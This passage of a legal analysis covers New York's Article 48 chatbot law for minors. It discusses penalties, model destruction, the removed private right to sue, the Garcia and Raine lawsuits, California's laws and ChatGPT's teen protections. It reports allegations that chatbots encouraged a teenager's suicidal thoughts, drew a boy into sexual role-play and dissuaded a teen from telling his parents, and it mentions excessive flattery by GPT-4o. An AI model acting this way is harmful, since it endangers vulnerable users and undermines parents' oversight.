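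In the consumer cases closest to this one, New York courts have most often counted the people affected. The leading example is the Appellate Division, First Department's *People v Image Plastic Surgery, LLC* (2022), about a clinic that advertised an unproven stem cell treatment. The trial judge imposed a penalty of $2,500 for each day the clinic's website was up, totalling $2,962,500. The appeal court cut this to $285,000 because the penalty was "more properly connected to the number of consumers affected". In the Nationwide case, the judge counted the 1,981 customers the company had signed up. In Giardino, the court instead counted ten documented incidents in which the rafting company's employees received tickets for working without the right licence. James could cite that decision in favour of counting conversations, but it involved so few incidents that the choice of what to count hardly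 mattered.

The courts in these cases also stayed well below the maximum of $5,000 per violation. The Nationwide judge imposed $100 per customer, or 2% of the maximum, and the Giardino court imposed $1,200 per incident, or 24%. Under Article 48, the same percentages would give $500 to $6,000 per child, or $500,000 to $6 million for the 1,000 children in the example.

A large AI company could expect to pay more than that, because judges consider a company's size and profits, and the businesses in those two cases were small. Judges also consider a company's good faith, its past violations and how bad its conduct was. The trial judge in the credit card case found one practice "particularly abhorrent" and penalized it with the full $500 that the law then allowed. James would surely use similar words about a chatbot that encouraged a child's suicide. In the Orbital case, the court rejected an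 argument that the penalties were unconstitutionally excessive, partly because they were well within the statutory limits.

### Destroying data and algorithms

Section 1802 treats the destruction of data and algorithms as a form of disgorgement. A company that violates the law may gain a store of children's conversations, or a model improved by them, and neither is easy to repay in cash. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1508* (Public.Law, 2024) shows that the SAFE for Kids Act has nearly the same clause, but that clause mentions only data, while Article 48 adds "any algorithm trained in such data".

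The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, has obtained this remedy several times. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, over allegations that the company had misled customers about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and any face recognition models it had developed with customers' pictures. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case about a weight-loss app for children. They agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete data collected from children under 13 without parental permission, and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

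Both companies accepted these terms in settlements, so neither case shows whether a judge would impose them after a contested trial. Both cases also involved specialised software rather than a general model with hundreds of millions of users.

Under Article 48, James would first have to show that the company obtained data unlawfully. That may be difficult, because the law mostly regulates what chatbots write, not what companies collect. A company that trained a model on selfies from age checks would clearly break section 1804, but it could argue that it obtained the selfies lawfully and only misused them. James might have a stronger case against a company whose chatbot posed as a girl's best friend. If the girl then told the chatbot her secrets, the company arguably obtained them by breaking the law.

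If the company trained its main model on those secrets, the clause, read literally, covers the whole model, even if the girl's messages were a billionth of the training data. Engineers can't reliably remove one person's messages from a finished model. They could return to a version saved before that training and repeat the later steps, or start again from scratch, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model.

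A judge is unlikely to order a company to destroy its main model over a small amount of data. Section 1802 lets James ask for destruction but doesn't require the court to grant it, and adults around the world may be using the same model lawfully. A more realistic order would cover the conversations and a smaller component, such as a version of the model that the company had tuned on teenagers' chats to make a character more engaging. But even a small chance of losing a main model would give James a strong position in settlement talks. A company's cheapest protection is to leave the conversations of minors, and of users whose age it hasn't checked, out of its training data.

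### Who gets the money?

Section 63 of the Executive Law (New York State Senate, *General duties*) requires the attorney general to pay civil penalties into the state treasury. Article 48 has no equivalent of Article 47's suicide prevention fund, so the legislature could spend penalties from chatbot cases on unrelated purposes, such as roads.

Restitution normally goes to the customers who paid. Article 48 does not specify who gets damages. A judge could set up a process for families to claim them, or compensate the state for its own costs, such as treatment that a public health programme paid for.

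James also has limited freedom to decide in a settlement how the money is spent. Section 63 bars state officials from agreeing to terms that give them, the company or a third party control over the spending. For example, she could not agree to have a chatbot company pay $5 million to a children's charity of her choice. An exception allows damages and restitution for people whom the company specifically harmed, if the settlement identifies them or provides a way to identify them. A settlement could therefore pay "every New York user under 18 whom the app told to keep secrets", and the company's logs would show who they were. Once money enters the state's funds, it can leave only if the legislature appropriates it, under the law in Justia's *Payments, Transfers and Deposits* (2025).

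Two of James's recent settlements show the difference. In September 2026 her office won more than $6 million for people who had made down payments on unfinished flats in Brooklyn. James wrote that the buyers can have their deposits back with interest or put the money towards their homes. A week earlier she had announced the Meta settlement, worth up to $17.1 billion nationally by her count, slightly less than the $18 billion that Levy reported. New York's share is up to $1.15 billion, which *Meta settlement could send New York up to $1.15 billion* (2026) describes as money for education, mental health services and programmes on unhealthy social media use. The flat buyers had receipts for exact sums, but most children harmed by a chatbot have losses that are hard to price, such as lost sleep or depression. A large settlement under Article 48 would therefore probably pay for services rather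 than pay families directly.

Families who have already settled their claims may get nothing more from the state's case. Peters held that the attorney general could not win restitution for credit card customers whose claims a class action had resolved. The state could still seek penalties and an injunction over the same conduct. Whether a family can bring its own case under Article 48 is a separate question.

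### Contract waivers and shell companies

Section 1802(3) voids any contract term that waives or obstructs liability under Article 48, or that shifts the liability to someone else in exchange for using the product. Suppose an app's terms make parents responsible for any fine that results from a child lying about her age. The company could not use that term to bill the parents for the penalty. The section expressly covers contracts of adhesion, the take-it-or-leave-it terms that people accept by clicking a button.

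Section 1802(4) deals with companies that hide their money. Imagine that a parent company puts a companion app in a subsidiary with $50,000 in the bank and collects the app's revenue as licence fees. If James won $5 million from the subsidiary, she would otherwise have little to collect. The court must make the affiliated companies jointly and severally liable, which means that the state can recover the full amount from any of them, if it finds that:

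- they took steps in setting up their corporate structure to "purposely and unreasonably" limit or avoid liability
- because of those steps, the structure would frustrate recovery

An ordinary subsidiary set up for tax reasons would probably not meet this test. James would need evidence of purpose, such as a lawyer's memo or a pattern of emptying the subsidiary's account. She also has other ways to hold affiliates and owners liable. The definition of an operator already includes some of them, and in the Orbital case the court held one of the people behind the scheme personally liable for restitution together with the companies.

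### Is the penalty large enough to deter?

Article 48's maximum penalty is high for New York consumer law but far below the RAISE Act's. The figures for deceptive practices and the RAISE Act come from the New York State Senate's *Civil penalty* (2023) and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*.

| Law | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|
| Deceptive practices and false advertising | $5,000 per violation |
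| SAFE for Kids Act | $5,000 per violation |
| Article 47 | $15,000 per day |
| Article 48 | $25,000 per violation |
| RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Whether Article 48 is harsher than the older Article 47 depends on how a judge counts violations. If the judge counted each feature, a company would owe more under Article 47 after two days. If the judge counted each child, the $25 million maximum in the example would equal more than four years of daily penalties under Article 47.

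None of these sums is large for OpenAI. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, 2026) put the company's revenue at about $50 billion a year at the end of November. At that rate it takes in $25,000 every 16 seconds, $25 million in less than five hours and $250 million in under two days. Even the Meta settlement came to about one month of Meta's sales, based on the 2025 revenue of $201 billion cited in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the settlement a "weak payoff attempt", according to *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm* (Eastman, 2026).

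The chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the penalty. Suppose unsafe features earn a company $40 million from teenagers, and it estimates a one-in-five chance that the state will sue and win. Disgorgement of the $40 million plus a $25 million penalty would then cost it $13 million on average, so breaking the law would still be profitable. With a $250 million penalty, the average cost would be $58 million, and the company would do better to comply. Disgorgement alone could never deter such a company, because it takes back only the gains, and only when the state wins.

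The argument that the law does deter companies doesn't depend only on the penalty. A company that breaks the law risks an order to redesign its product, the loss of a model and months of bad publicity. Complying means giving up some engagement among minors, which may be worth little to a business that earns most of its money from adults and employers. The money matters more to small companies, since $6 million could bankrupt many makers of companion apps, but judges may order smaller amounts. In the credit card case, the trial court chose penalties that the bank could pay without destroying its business, and the Nationwide judge thought $198,100 was enough to prevent future misconduct.

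For OpenAI or Google, the penalty alone is probably too small to change a product decision unless a judge counts each conversation as a separate violation. An injunction would matter more, because it would apply to every minor in New York while it was in force, and a company that paid the penalty and carried on as before would risk contempt of court.

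## Can an injured child or family sue under the law?

Only the attorney general can sue under Article 48. The first draft would have let injured people sue, but lawmakers removed that right in May 2026. Families can still sue chatbot companies under older New York law. Their best claims appear to be negligence and product liability. Parents in California and Florida have brought such cases over the deaths of their sons, though neither case had produced a verdict by November 2026.

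### What the first draft would have allowed

Under the Senate's January draft, "any individual who suffers injury" from a violation could have sued. Suppose a chatbot praises a 15-year-old in Utica for skipping meals and tells her to hide it from the school nurse. She ends up in the hospital, and her parents get a $40,000 bill. The family could have asked for actual damages to cover the bill and the girl's suffering, and for punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. They could also have asked for refunds, the company's profits from the violation, a court order and their lawyers' fees.

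The fees might have determined whether the family sued. In American courts each side normally pays its own lawyers, and a case that needs doctors and software engineers as witnesses can easily cost more than $40,000.

The draft would also have made causation easier to prove. If a chatbot encouraged a user to harm herself and she then did so, the court would have presumed that the chatbot caused the injury or contributed to it. The company could have rebutted this, perhaps with records showing that the user had stopped eating months before she opened the app. Without the presumption, the family has to prove that the chatbot's words contributed to the injury, which is often the hardest part of a case about an illness with many causes.

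### When lawmakers removed the right

The Senate and the Assembly each printed several versions of the bill. The dates come from FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *Prohibits artificial intelligence companions from using features which are considered unsafe* (2026) and its page for the Assembly bill.

| Date in 2026 | Senate print | Assembly print | Private right of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | S9051 | None yet | Yes |
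| 23 March | No change | A10379-A | Yes |
| 11 May | S9051-A | A10379-B | No |
| 1 June | S9051-B (final) | A10379-C | No |

The Assembly's March version of the bill kept the January wording, including the presumption. Both houses then dropped the whole subdivision on the same day, so the sponsors must have agreed on the change.

No public explanation has surfaced for the removal of the right to sue. The Business Council had argued for enforcement by the attorney general alone in a memo dated Saturday, 9 May, and the new prints of the bill appeared that Monday. The memo may have been too late to cause the change, since redrafting a bill and getting two houses to agree usually takes longer than a weekend, but business groups may well have made the same argument privately beforehand. The May prints also dropped the ban on the word "I", which the Council had opposed, but kept the $25,000 penalty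 it disliked. That looks like a compromise, though the timing can't prove it. Common Sense Media, which helped develop the bill, described only the attorney general's powers in its fact sheet of 19 May and did not mention the lost right.

The New York State Senate's final print of the bill still defines "responsible party" but doesn't use the term anywhere else. In the draft, it meant the people and companies that an injured person could sue. Legislators deleted the provision allowing those private suits, so the remaining definition doesn't give anyone a right to sue.

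Some news coverage describes the deleted right to sue as if it were still in the bill. Hoodline's *Albany Moves To Pull Plug On Risky AI Chatbots For Kids* (2026), an AI-assisted article from 6 June, reported that the bill "allows affected users to pursue civil claims", almost four weeks after that right was removed. Readers may also confuse the bill with a separate New York chatbot bill that did let users sue, which StateScoop covered as part of the same legislative package.

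### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the company behind Character.AI in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with its chatbots, especially one that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. She alleged that the chatbots drew him into romantic and sexual role-play and that the company had released a dangerous product to children without proper warnings. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company. Her claims included negligence, product liability, wrongful death and deceptive business practices.

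In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's case go ahead. The judge treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed, and declined at that stage to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. The ruling assumed Garcia's allegations were true without deciding whether they were, and New York courts don't have to follow it.

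The two companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* cited the settlement of several such suits, including Garcia's and one from New York, as a reason for urgency. Because Garcia's case settled, no jury will decide whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death. The companies did not publish the terms, so other families can't tell what the claims were worth.

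The case still influenced how lawyers write these complaints. Companies tend to argue that a chatbot's replies are expression, according to *AI Product Liability* (2026), a review of the litigation by the law firm K&L Gates. Plaintiffs respond by challenging the system around the replies, such as its guardrails, default settings and marketing.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from telling his parents, according to *Raine v. OpenAI*, an encyclopedia entry on the case. Such conduct by a chatbot toward a minor in New York would probably violate paragraphs (i) and (j) if it occurred after Article 48 took effect.

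The parents are suing for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Strict liability doesn't require proof that the company was careless. One of their better arguments, reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), is that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If that's true, OpenAI already had a safer design.

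OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing, it called the death a tragedy, said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and cited his statements that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, ThePrint reported. New York's deleted presumption, written for this kind of dispute, would have required OpenAI to show that ChatGPT did not contribute to the death. Without it, the burden of proof is on the Raines. A judge or jury could believe both that Adam was already at risk and that the chatbot made things worse.

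In February 2026 a California court put twelve suits against OpenAI under joint management in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Superior Court of California's order (2026) lists Raine among them. One judge handles the shared questions before trial, such as whether ChatGPT counts as a product, while each family keeps its own claim.

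By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Swift thought the litigation could last for years. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix counted five new private complaints that week, including a proposed class action over the collection of children's data. In November, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described families in San Francisco still waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible.

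### Which claims could a New York family bring?

Article 48 doesn't mention ordinary injury claims, and New York courts don't normally assume that a statute abolishes claims it doesn't mention. In 2011 the state's highest court held that the Martin Act, a securities law that only the attorney general can enforce, did not block investors' ordinary claims unless those claims depended entirely on the act. A family should therefore be able to sue over the same conversations as the attorney general, provided the family's claim could succeed without Article 48.

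| Claim | What the family must prove | How it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed the child reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused an injury | Strong on bad facts |
| Product liability | A defective design or missing warning caused the injury | Promising but unsettled |
| Breach of Article 48, within a negligence case | A violation that led to the kind of harm the law aims to prevent | Useful support |
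| Deceptive practices, section 349 | A misleading statement to consumers that caused a loss | Good for refunds, weaker for injuries |
| Implied right to sue under Article 48 | The legislature meant to allow private suits without stating so | Very weak |

A **negligence** claim fits the Utica family's case well if the company knew its chatbot praised fasting and did little about it. The company would probably dispute that it owed the girl any duty, but it has a more direct relationship with her than a publisher has with a reader, because its product answered her personally. It would also blame her illness, her parents or her friends. Under New York's comparative fault rule, the girl's own share of the blame would reduce her damages but wouldn't end the case.

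When a child has died by suicide, the defendant can also argue that the suicide was the child's own act. New York's highest court held in *Fuller v. Preis* (1974) that a suicide doesn't automatically break the chain of causation, so a family with good evidence can still win. But New York has traditionally limited wrongful death damages to financial losses, which are small when a teenager dies, and has not compensated parents for grief. The family can also claim for what the child suffered before death.

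A **product liability** claim focuses on the chatbot rather than the company's conduct. To prove a design defect in New York, a family must show that the product was not reasonably safe and that a safer design was feasible. The Raines' allegation about copyright blocking would be useful evidence here. But New York's rules developed around machines and drugs, and it is unsettled how far they apply to software that writes a new answer each time, so a careful lawyer would also plead negligence.

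**A breach of Article 48** could strengthen a negligence case. In New York, violating a state statute that imposes a specific safety duty is often negligence in itself. Judges may be reluctant to treat Article 48 this way, because that would come close to restoring the right to sue that the legislature deleted. A plaintiff could more realistically use the breach as evidence of what reasonable care required. In the Utica case, a breach of the rule against promoting disordered eating would carry weight, and a breach of the flattery rule would carry much less. Under either approach, the conduct must occur after the law takes effect.

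A victory by the attorney general could also help a family. If she proved at trial that a company's chatbot promoted fasting to minors, the family could ask another court to treat that finding as established. But most cases settle, and a settlement in which the company admits nothing wouldn't have this effect.

**Section 349** expressly lets individuals sue over deceptive practices. A father who paid for an app because the company advertised it as safe for teenagers could recover his actual losses or $50, whichever is more. If the company acted knowingly, a judge can triple his damages, up to $1,000. The judge can also order the company to pay his legal fees. These sums suit a dispute over subscriptions. To recover the $40,000, the Utica family would have to show that the advertisement, and not just the chatbot, led to the hospital stay. Flattery and emotional questions may not involve any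 false statement.

A suit based on an **implied right** is almost certain to fail. New York courts ask whether the statute protects the plaintiff's group, whether private suits would promote its purpose, and whether they would fit the legislature's enforcement scheme. Children clearly belong to the protected group, and more lawsuits would arguably promote the purpose. But private suits don't fit the scheme, because the legislature considered them and deleted them, leaving enforcement to the attorney general. In *Sheehy v. Big Flats Community Day* (1989), the state's highest court refused an implied right even to a 17-year-old who relied on the law against giving alcohol to minors.

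An injured child in New York generally has until her 21st birthday to sue for negligence, but her parents have only three years to claim the medical bills they paid, and a wrongful death claim expires two years after the death. The app's terms may also require private arbitration, but a minor can usually cancel a contract she has signed, so she has a decent argument against it. The ban on liability waivers in section 1802(3) would help her less, because she isn't suing under Article 48.

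### How California lets families sue

California has two chatbot laws that let private individuals sue. SB 243 (enacted text in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots*, 2025) took effect in January 2026. A person injured by a violation can recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, and can also get lawyers' fees and a court order, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). That document analyzes the bill that became the second law.

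Governor Gavin Newsom signed that second law, SB 1119, officially named "Adam's Law", on 10 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) lets a child who suffers "actual harm", or a parent acting for the child, sue for actual damages, fees and a court order. A financial loss must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. Earlier versions offered punitive damages, as the successive summaries collected by CalMatters (2026) show, but the final one doesn't mention them.

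New York's list includes many of the behaviours in SB 1119, such as claiming to be human, excessive flattery and encouraging a child to conceal use of the chatbot. But California requires only "reasonable measures" to prevent them, so a Californian family has to show that the company's precautions were inadequate. SB 1119 also requires companies to keep conversations that indicate serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years. This duty applies once a company has alerted a parent to an imminent danger or knows that a child has died or been seriously hurt. Article 48 does not require this, so a New York family should save its own copies.

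The switch between the two laws seems to leave a six-month gap. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards users known to be minors, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 under California's usual rule, but the new duties that families can sue over don't start until 1 July. During the gap, a child in California could apparently sue only over the protections that SB 243 gives users of every age, such as its suicide protocol.

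These laws protect users in California, so the Utica family probably couldn't rely on them. The family could still bring an ordinary negligence or product liability claim in California, as families from several other states have done against OpenAI. The court would have to decide which state's law applied.

### Should one public office do all the enforcing?

The Business Council mainly worried that private suits would attract "plaintiff's attorneys seeking settlements rather than consumers seeking genuine protection". That worry is somewhat justified because Article 48 has vague rules and no grace period for fixing a mistake. The attorney general can choose not to sue over a chatbot that calls a poem beautiful, but some private lawyers would sue. A small tutoring company might then pay $30,000 to settle a weak case that would cost $200,000 to defend.

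The draft let only people who had suffered an injury sue, and it set no minimum payment per violation, so a lawyer would have earned little by suing over a chatbot's compliment that hurt nobody. The Council therefore exaggerated the danger when it objected that the draft did not require a "concrete, measurable injury". The possibility of punitive damages was a better reason for concern.

The argument for private suits is that one office with many other laws to enforce will miss cases, and that a future attorney general may care less about chatbots. In StateScoop's article on the other New York bill, Maine's attorney general, Aaron Frey, says the private right of action has a "significant deterrent effect". His view is notable because his own office would face no competition from private suits if lawmakers left that right out.

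The record so far supports Frey. The Raines sued OpenAI about ten months before Florida became the first state to do so, and Garcia had sued Character.AI ten months before that. Families learned of the danger first and had the strongest reason to act. They also sued without a special statute, which suggests New York's decision will matter least in the worst cases, where a child has died and lawyers will work for a share of the damages.

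It will matter more to families like the one in Utica, whose loss is serious but whose damages would be too small to cover the cost of a long court fight over causation. The attorney general could seek damages in such a case but is unlikely to sue over one hospital bill. A right to sue as narrow as California's, with legal fees for the winner and no punitive damages, would have helped that family while avoiding most of what the Business Council feared.

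## How are OpenAI and other companies changing their chatbots for New York minors?

By early December 2026, no major chatbot company had announced a change specifically for New York. OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta, Google, xAI, Anthropic, Snap and Replika all have policies on minors, but these apply nationwide or worldwide. The companies may be preparing changes privately, or waiting to see whether the legislature moves the start date to June.

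OpenAI comes closest with a teenage version of ChatGPT. The company launched it in August, ten weeks before Governor Hochul signed Article 48, and did not present it as a response to New York. OpenAI's rules for this version already forbid most of the sexual and self-harm content on New York's list. But the chatbot can still use personal details from earlier conversations, and no published rule stops it from giving a teenager its opinion.

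### How ChatGPT decides who is a teenager

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users get the teenage version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18.

The software estimates a user's age from how they use the account. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals such as general conversation topics, the times of day when the user is active and how long the account has existed. A user who signed up in September and asks about quadratic equations every evening will probably look younger than one who has drafted invoices on weekday mornings since 2023. The estimate can override the birth date a user entered. It can also change, so an adult may get the teenage version after years with the ordinary one.

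That adult receives an email and can verify her age through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie or a government ID. Persona tells OpenAI her birth date or estimated age but doesn't pass on the photo. If she passes, OpenAI removes the teenage protections and stops estimating her age.

It is less clear which version people get when the software can't reliably determine their age. OpenAI promised in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) to use the under-18 version whenever it wasn't confident about someone's age, but the current help page doesn't repeat that promise. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, a short comparison table, lists the adult version as the default for adults and the teenage version as the default for teenagers, which leaves it unclear which version applies to an account that could belong to either.

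Article 48 requires the cautious default because finding no sign that a user is a child doesn't count as determining that the user is an adult.

The system would need other changes for New York. Persona deletes a selfie or ID within seven days, but Article 48 requires deletion "immediately" after the attempt. OpenAI also doesn't offer Persona checks to every account, but the law's interim rules require a choice of methods. Once the SAFE for Kids rules apply, age prediction would need a certificate showing that it meets the state's accuracy limits.

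OpenAI's help page gives no error rate for its age-prediction system. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. If that rate were the same at every age, the system would exceed New York's error limits for all minors except 17-year-olds. OpenAI has had months to improve the system since then, so the figure doesn't measure its current accuracy, but it is a reason to ask for a new test.

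### The rules for teenage conversations

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. In December 2025 the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which put safety ahead of other goals and encourage teenagers to seek help from people offline. The principles call for extra care with self-harm, sexual or romantic role-play, dangerous activities, drugs, disordered eating and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour.

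Under an update announced with the August launch, ChatGPT also should not use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. For example, if a 14-year-old asks whether the chatbot missed her, it should not suggest that it did.

These rules describe intended behaviour, which models don't always follow. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which predates the teenage principles, acknowledged that the company's models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

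The product also differs from the adult version. Study mode guides a student through a problem with questions and hints, and the chatbot may suggest it when a teenager seems to want a finished homework answer. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*, the product may also remind teenagers to take a break and remind them that ChatGPT is an AI tool. These reminders help OpenAI comply with New York's rule against deceiving minors about the chatbot, but they don't make an otherwise forbidden reply lawful.

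### What parents can control

According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent who links an account to a teenager's can set quiet hours, when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT, and turn off voice conversations, image generation or saved memories. The parent cannot read the conversations, but trained reviewers may alert the parent to a serious concern about self-harm or disordered eating. OpenAI may also send an alert when it acts against an account over violence. Either person can unlink the accounts at any time, though the parent gets a notice if the teenager does.

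These controls don't relieve OpenAI of its duties under Article 48, which has no exception for parental consent. One of them, "Reduce sensitive content", could even lead to a violation. It limits sexual, romantic and violent role-play, among other things, but OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* says a linked parent may be able to turn it off. Other protections for teenagers may still block the role-play, but if the chatbot does play a 16-year-old's girlfriend, a parent's permission is no defence. OpenAI could avoid the problem by preventing parents in New York from turning the setting off.

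Another setting, on by default, lets OpenAI use a teenager's conversations to improve its models. If the state wins a case, a court could order OpenAI to destroy algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. Turning the setting off for New York minors would leave OpenAI with less training data, but the state would then find it much harder to argue that a main model was trained on such data.

### ChatGPT for Teens compared with New York's list

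The table compares OpenAI's published rules with the twelve unsafe features. "Already blocked" means the rules forbid the behaviour, though a model may still break them.

| Unsafe feature | Position in ChatGPT for Teens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Seeming human or alive | Partly blocked | It should not imply feelings or consciousness, but OpenAI doesn't clearly rule out playing a human character in a harmless scene |
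| (b) Claiming a relationship or authority role | Partly blocked | The rules exclude romance, but not clearly the role of tutor or coach |
| (c) Personal opinions and emotional appeals | Still allowed, at least for opinions | OpenAI has announced no teenage rule against opinions |
| (d) Flattery or sycophancy | Partly blocked | OpenAI's general rules discourage sycophancy but leave room for praise |
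| (e) Unprompted emotional questions or comments | Unknown | The rule against emotional dependence may stop some of them |
| (f) Old health or personal information | Still allowed | Memory can carry details between conversations |
| (g) Deception about being a machine | Already blocked | The product identifies itself as AI, and the rules forbid implying feelings |
| (h) Features added by regulation | Nothing to block yet | The attorney general has issued no such regulation |
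| (i) Promoting self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse | Already blocked | These subjects have extra safeguards |
| (j) Encouraging secrecy or isolation | Partly blocked | The rules favour offline help, but the announced secrecy rule concerns unsafe behaviour, while New York's covers any secrecy about the chats |
| (k) Putting engagement above guardrails | Unknown | The answer depends on internal decisions and tests |
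| (l) Sexually explicit content | Already blocked by default | A parent may be able to loosen one of the safeguards |

OpenAI could close some of these gaps with small changes, such as barring the chatbot from calling itself a pupil's tutor. Memory, opinions and praise are harder to change because they help make the product useful.

### Memory and the twelve-hour limit

ChatGPT can remember details about a user in two ways. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains that saved memories hold details a user has asked ChatGPT to keep, while a separate setting lets it draw on other details from past chats. In OpenAI's example, someone who once mentioned liking Thai food later asks what to have for lunch, and ChatGPT considers that preference.

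The same function can break New York's law when the detail is more personal. Suppose a 16-year-old in Buffalo writes about her parents' divorce on Sunday and asks for college essay topics on Thursday. If ChatGPT suggests writing about the divorce, it has used a personal matter from an earlier session, which paragraph (f) forbids.

The simplest fix is to turn off both saved memories and access to past chats for every New Yorker whom OpenAI hasn't shown to be an adult. Turning off saved memories alone would leave past chats available. The change should take little engineering work, since both settings already exist, but users would have to repeat themselves. For example, a boy with dyslexia who wants short paragraphs would have to ask for them in every new conversation.

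OpenAI could instead sort memories by subject. It could probably keep a note such as "prefers worked examples", but it would have to delete "takes medication for anxiety". Many notes fall between those two, such as "practises piano at her grandmother's on Thursdays". Software that sorts millions of notes will misclassify some, and each mistake could later lead to a forbidden reply.

Even with memory off, a chatbot can break the rule within one long conversation, because it normally receives the earlier messages along with each new one. If a boy mentions his insomnia at 8 a.m. and returns to the same conversation at 9 p.m., thirteen hours have passed, and the chatbot is no longer allowed to use what he wrote. According to OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, ChatGPT already leaves out parts of very long conversations, favouring the newest messages. For New York, it would have to select messages by time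 as well as length, or start a new conversation each day. The boy might find it strange that the chatbot ignores a message he can still see on his screen.

As in the peanut allergy example, the limit could make the chatbot less safe. If a girl writes on Sunday that she wants to die, that message is the best reason to be careful when she asks about a medicine on Monday. A sensible company would probably keep using such warning signs and accept the small legal risk.

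ChatGPT's Health feature lets eligible American teenagers connect Apple Health and supported medical records. It is on by default, but the teenager has to connect each source. A company could argue that a hospital record isn't information "acquired from the user". The state would answer that the user supplied it by giving permission. OpenAI could avoid this dispute by turning Health off for minors in New York, but that would take a valuable tool away from teenagers who use it to follow a chronic illness.

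### Answers phrased as opinions

Paragraph (c) concerns how a chatbot frames its answers, so a company can comply partly by rewording them. Even when a teenager asks which title it likes, the chatbot can reply, "The second title is shorter and names the subject." That gives the same help as "I like your second title better" without stating a personal opinion.

OpenAI could impose such a rule through the "system" instructions in its Model Spec, which it can vary by a user's age and which neither users nor outside developers can override. It could add an instruction for New York to give reasons and never preferences. It could also run a second program that checks each reply before the teenager sees it.

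Neither step would catch everything. Suppose, using invented figures, that one reply in 50 contains an opinion and the checker catches 95% of those replies. One reply in 1,000 would still break the rule, so a teenager who receives 40 replies a day would see a violation about every 25 days. Even a filter with a high catch rate can therefore leave a company with many violations across the state.

A crude filter that deletes "I think" would also do some harm, because the phrase signals that an answer may be wrong. Without it, a chatbot that writes "I think the answer is 12, but check the sign" would sound more certain than it should. Advice is harder to filter. A chatbot that may not write "I think you should apologise to your sister" can write "An apology would probably help", which may influence a child just as much while sounding more objective.

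### Praise and warmth

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users complained that the chatbot praised almost anything they wrote. In August 2025, after other users found the new GPT-5 too cold, the company made it friendlier, with remarks such as "Good question" and "Great start". OpenAI called these genuine touches and said its tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

New York may not accept that distinction if the chatbot opens every reply with "Great start", no matter how the essay begins. The safest version for a New York teenager would praise something specific, such as "Your second paragraph gives a reason for each claim." A teacher might also prefer this, since the pupil learns what to repeat.

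It is harder to decide how warm the chatbot should be when a child is upset. If a boy writes that his friends have dropped him, paragraph (e) should allow the reply "That sounds painful" because it responds directly to what he wrote. "I'm always here for you" would probably break paragraph (b) because it suggests a relationship. A company that worries about the difference may remove both sentences. The boy would then get an impersonal list of helplines and might leave for a companion app that doesn't comply with the law.

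OpenAI could reduce that risk by having child psychologists write and test examples of acceptable warmth. That would cost more than a blanket ban on emotional language, because reviewers would have to read long conversations, but it would give the company better evidence of good faith.

### Four ways to comply

According to Popular AI, a company can either drop the unsafe features in New York or check that the people who want them are adults. It can do this in four ways.

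A company could build a stricter mode just for New York. This would affect the fewest users, since the state has about 6% of the country's population. But the mode would have to cover people of unknown age as well as known minors, and the company would have to maintain and test a separate version. The company would also need to know which users are in the state. If a service had 600,000 minors in New York and wrongly placed 3% of them elsewhere, it would give 18,000 children the wrong version.

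The company could give all American minors the same strict mode. It would then test one teenage product, and confusing New York with New Jersey would no longer matter for users it already treats as minors. It would still need a way to restrict New Yorkers whose age it doesn't know. The main drawback is that teenagers elsewhere would lose the chatbot's memory and some of its friendliness because of a law that doesn't protect them. That drawback may seem smaller if other states pass similar laws. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that New York's and California's approaches could become models when legislatures return in 2027.

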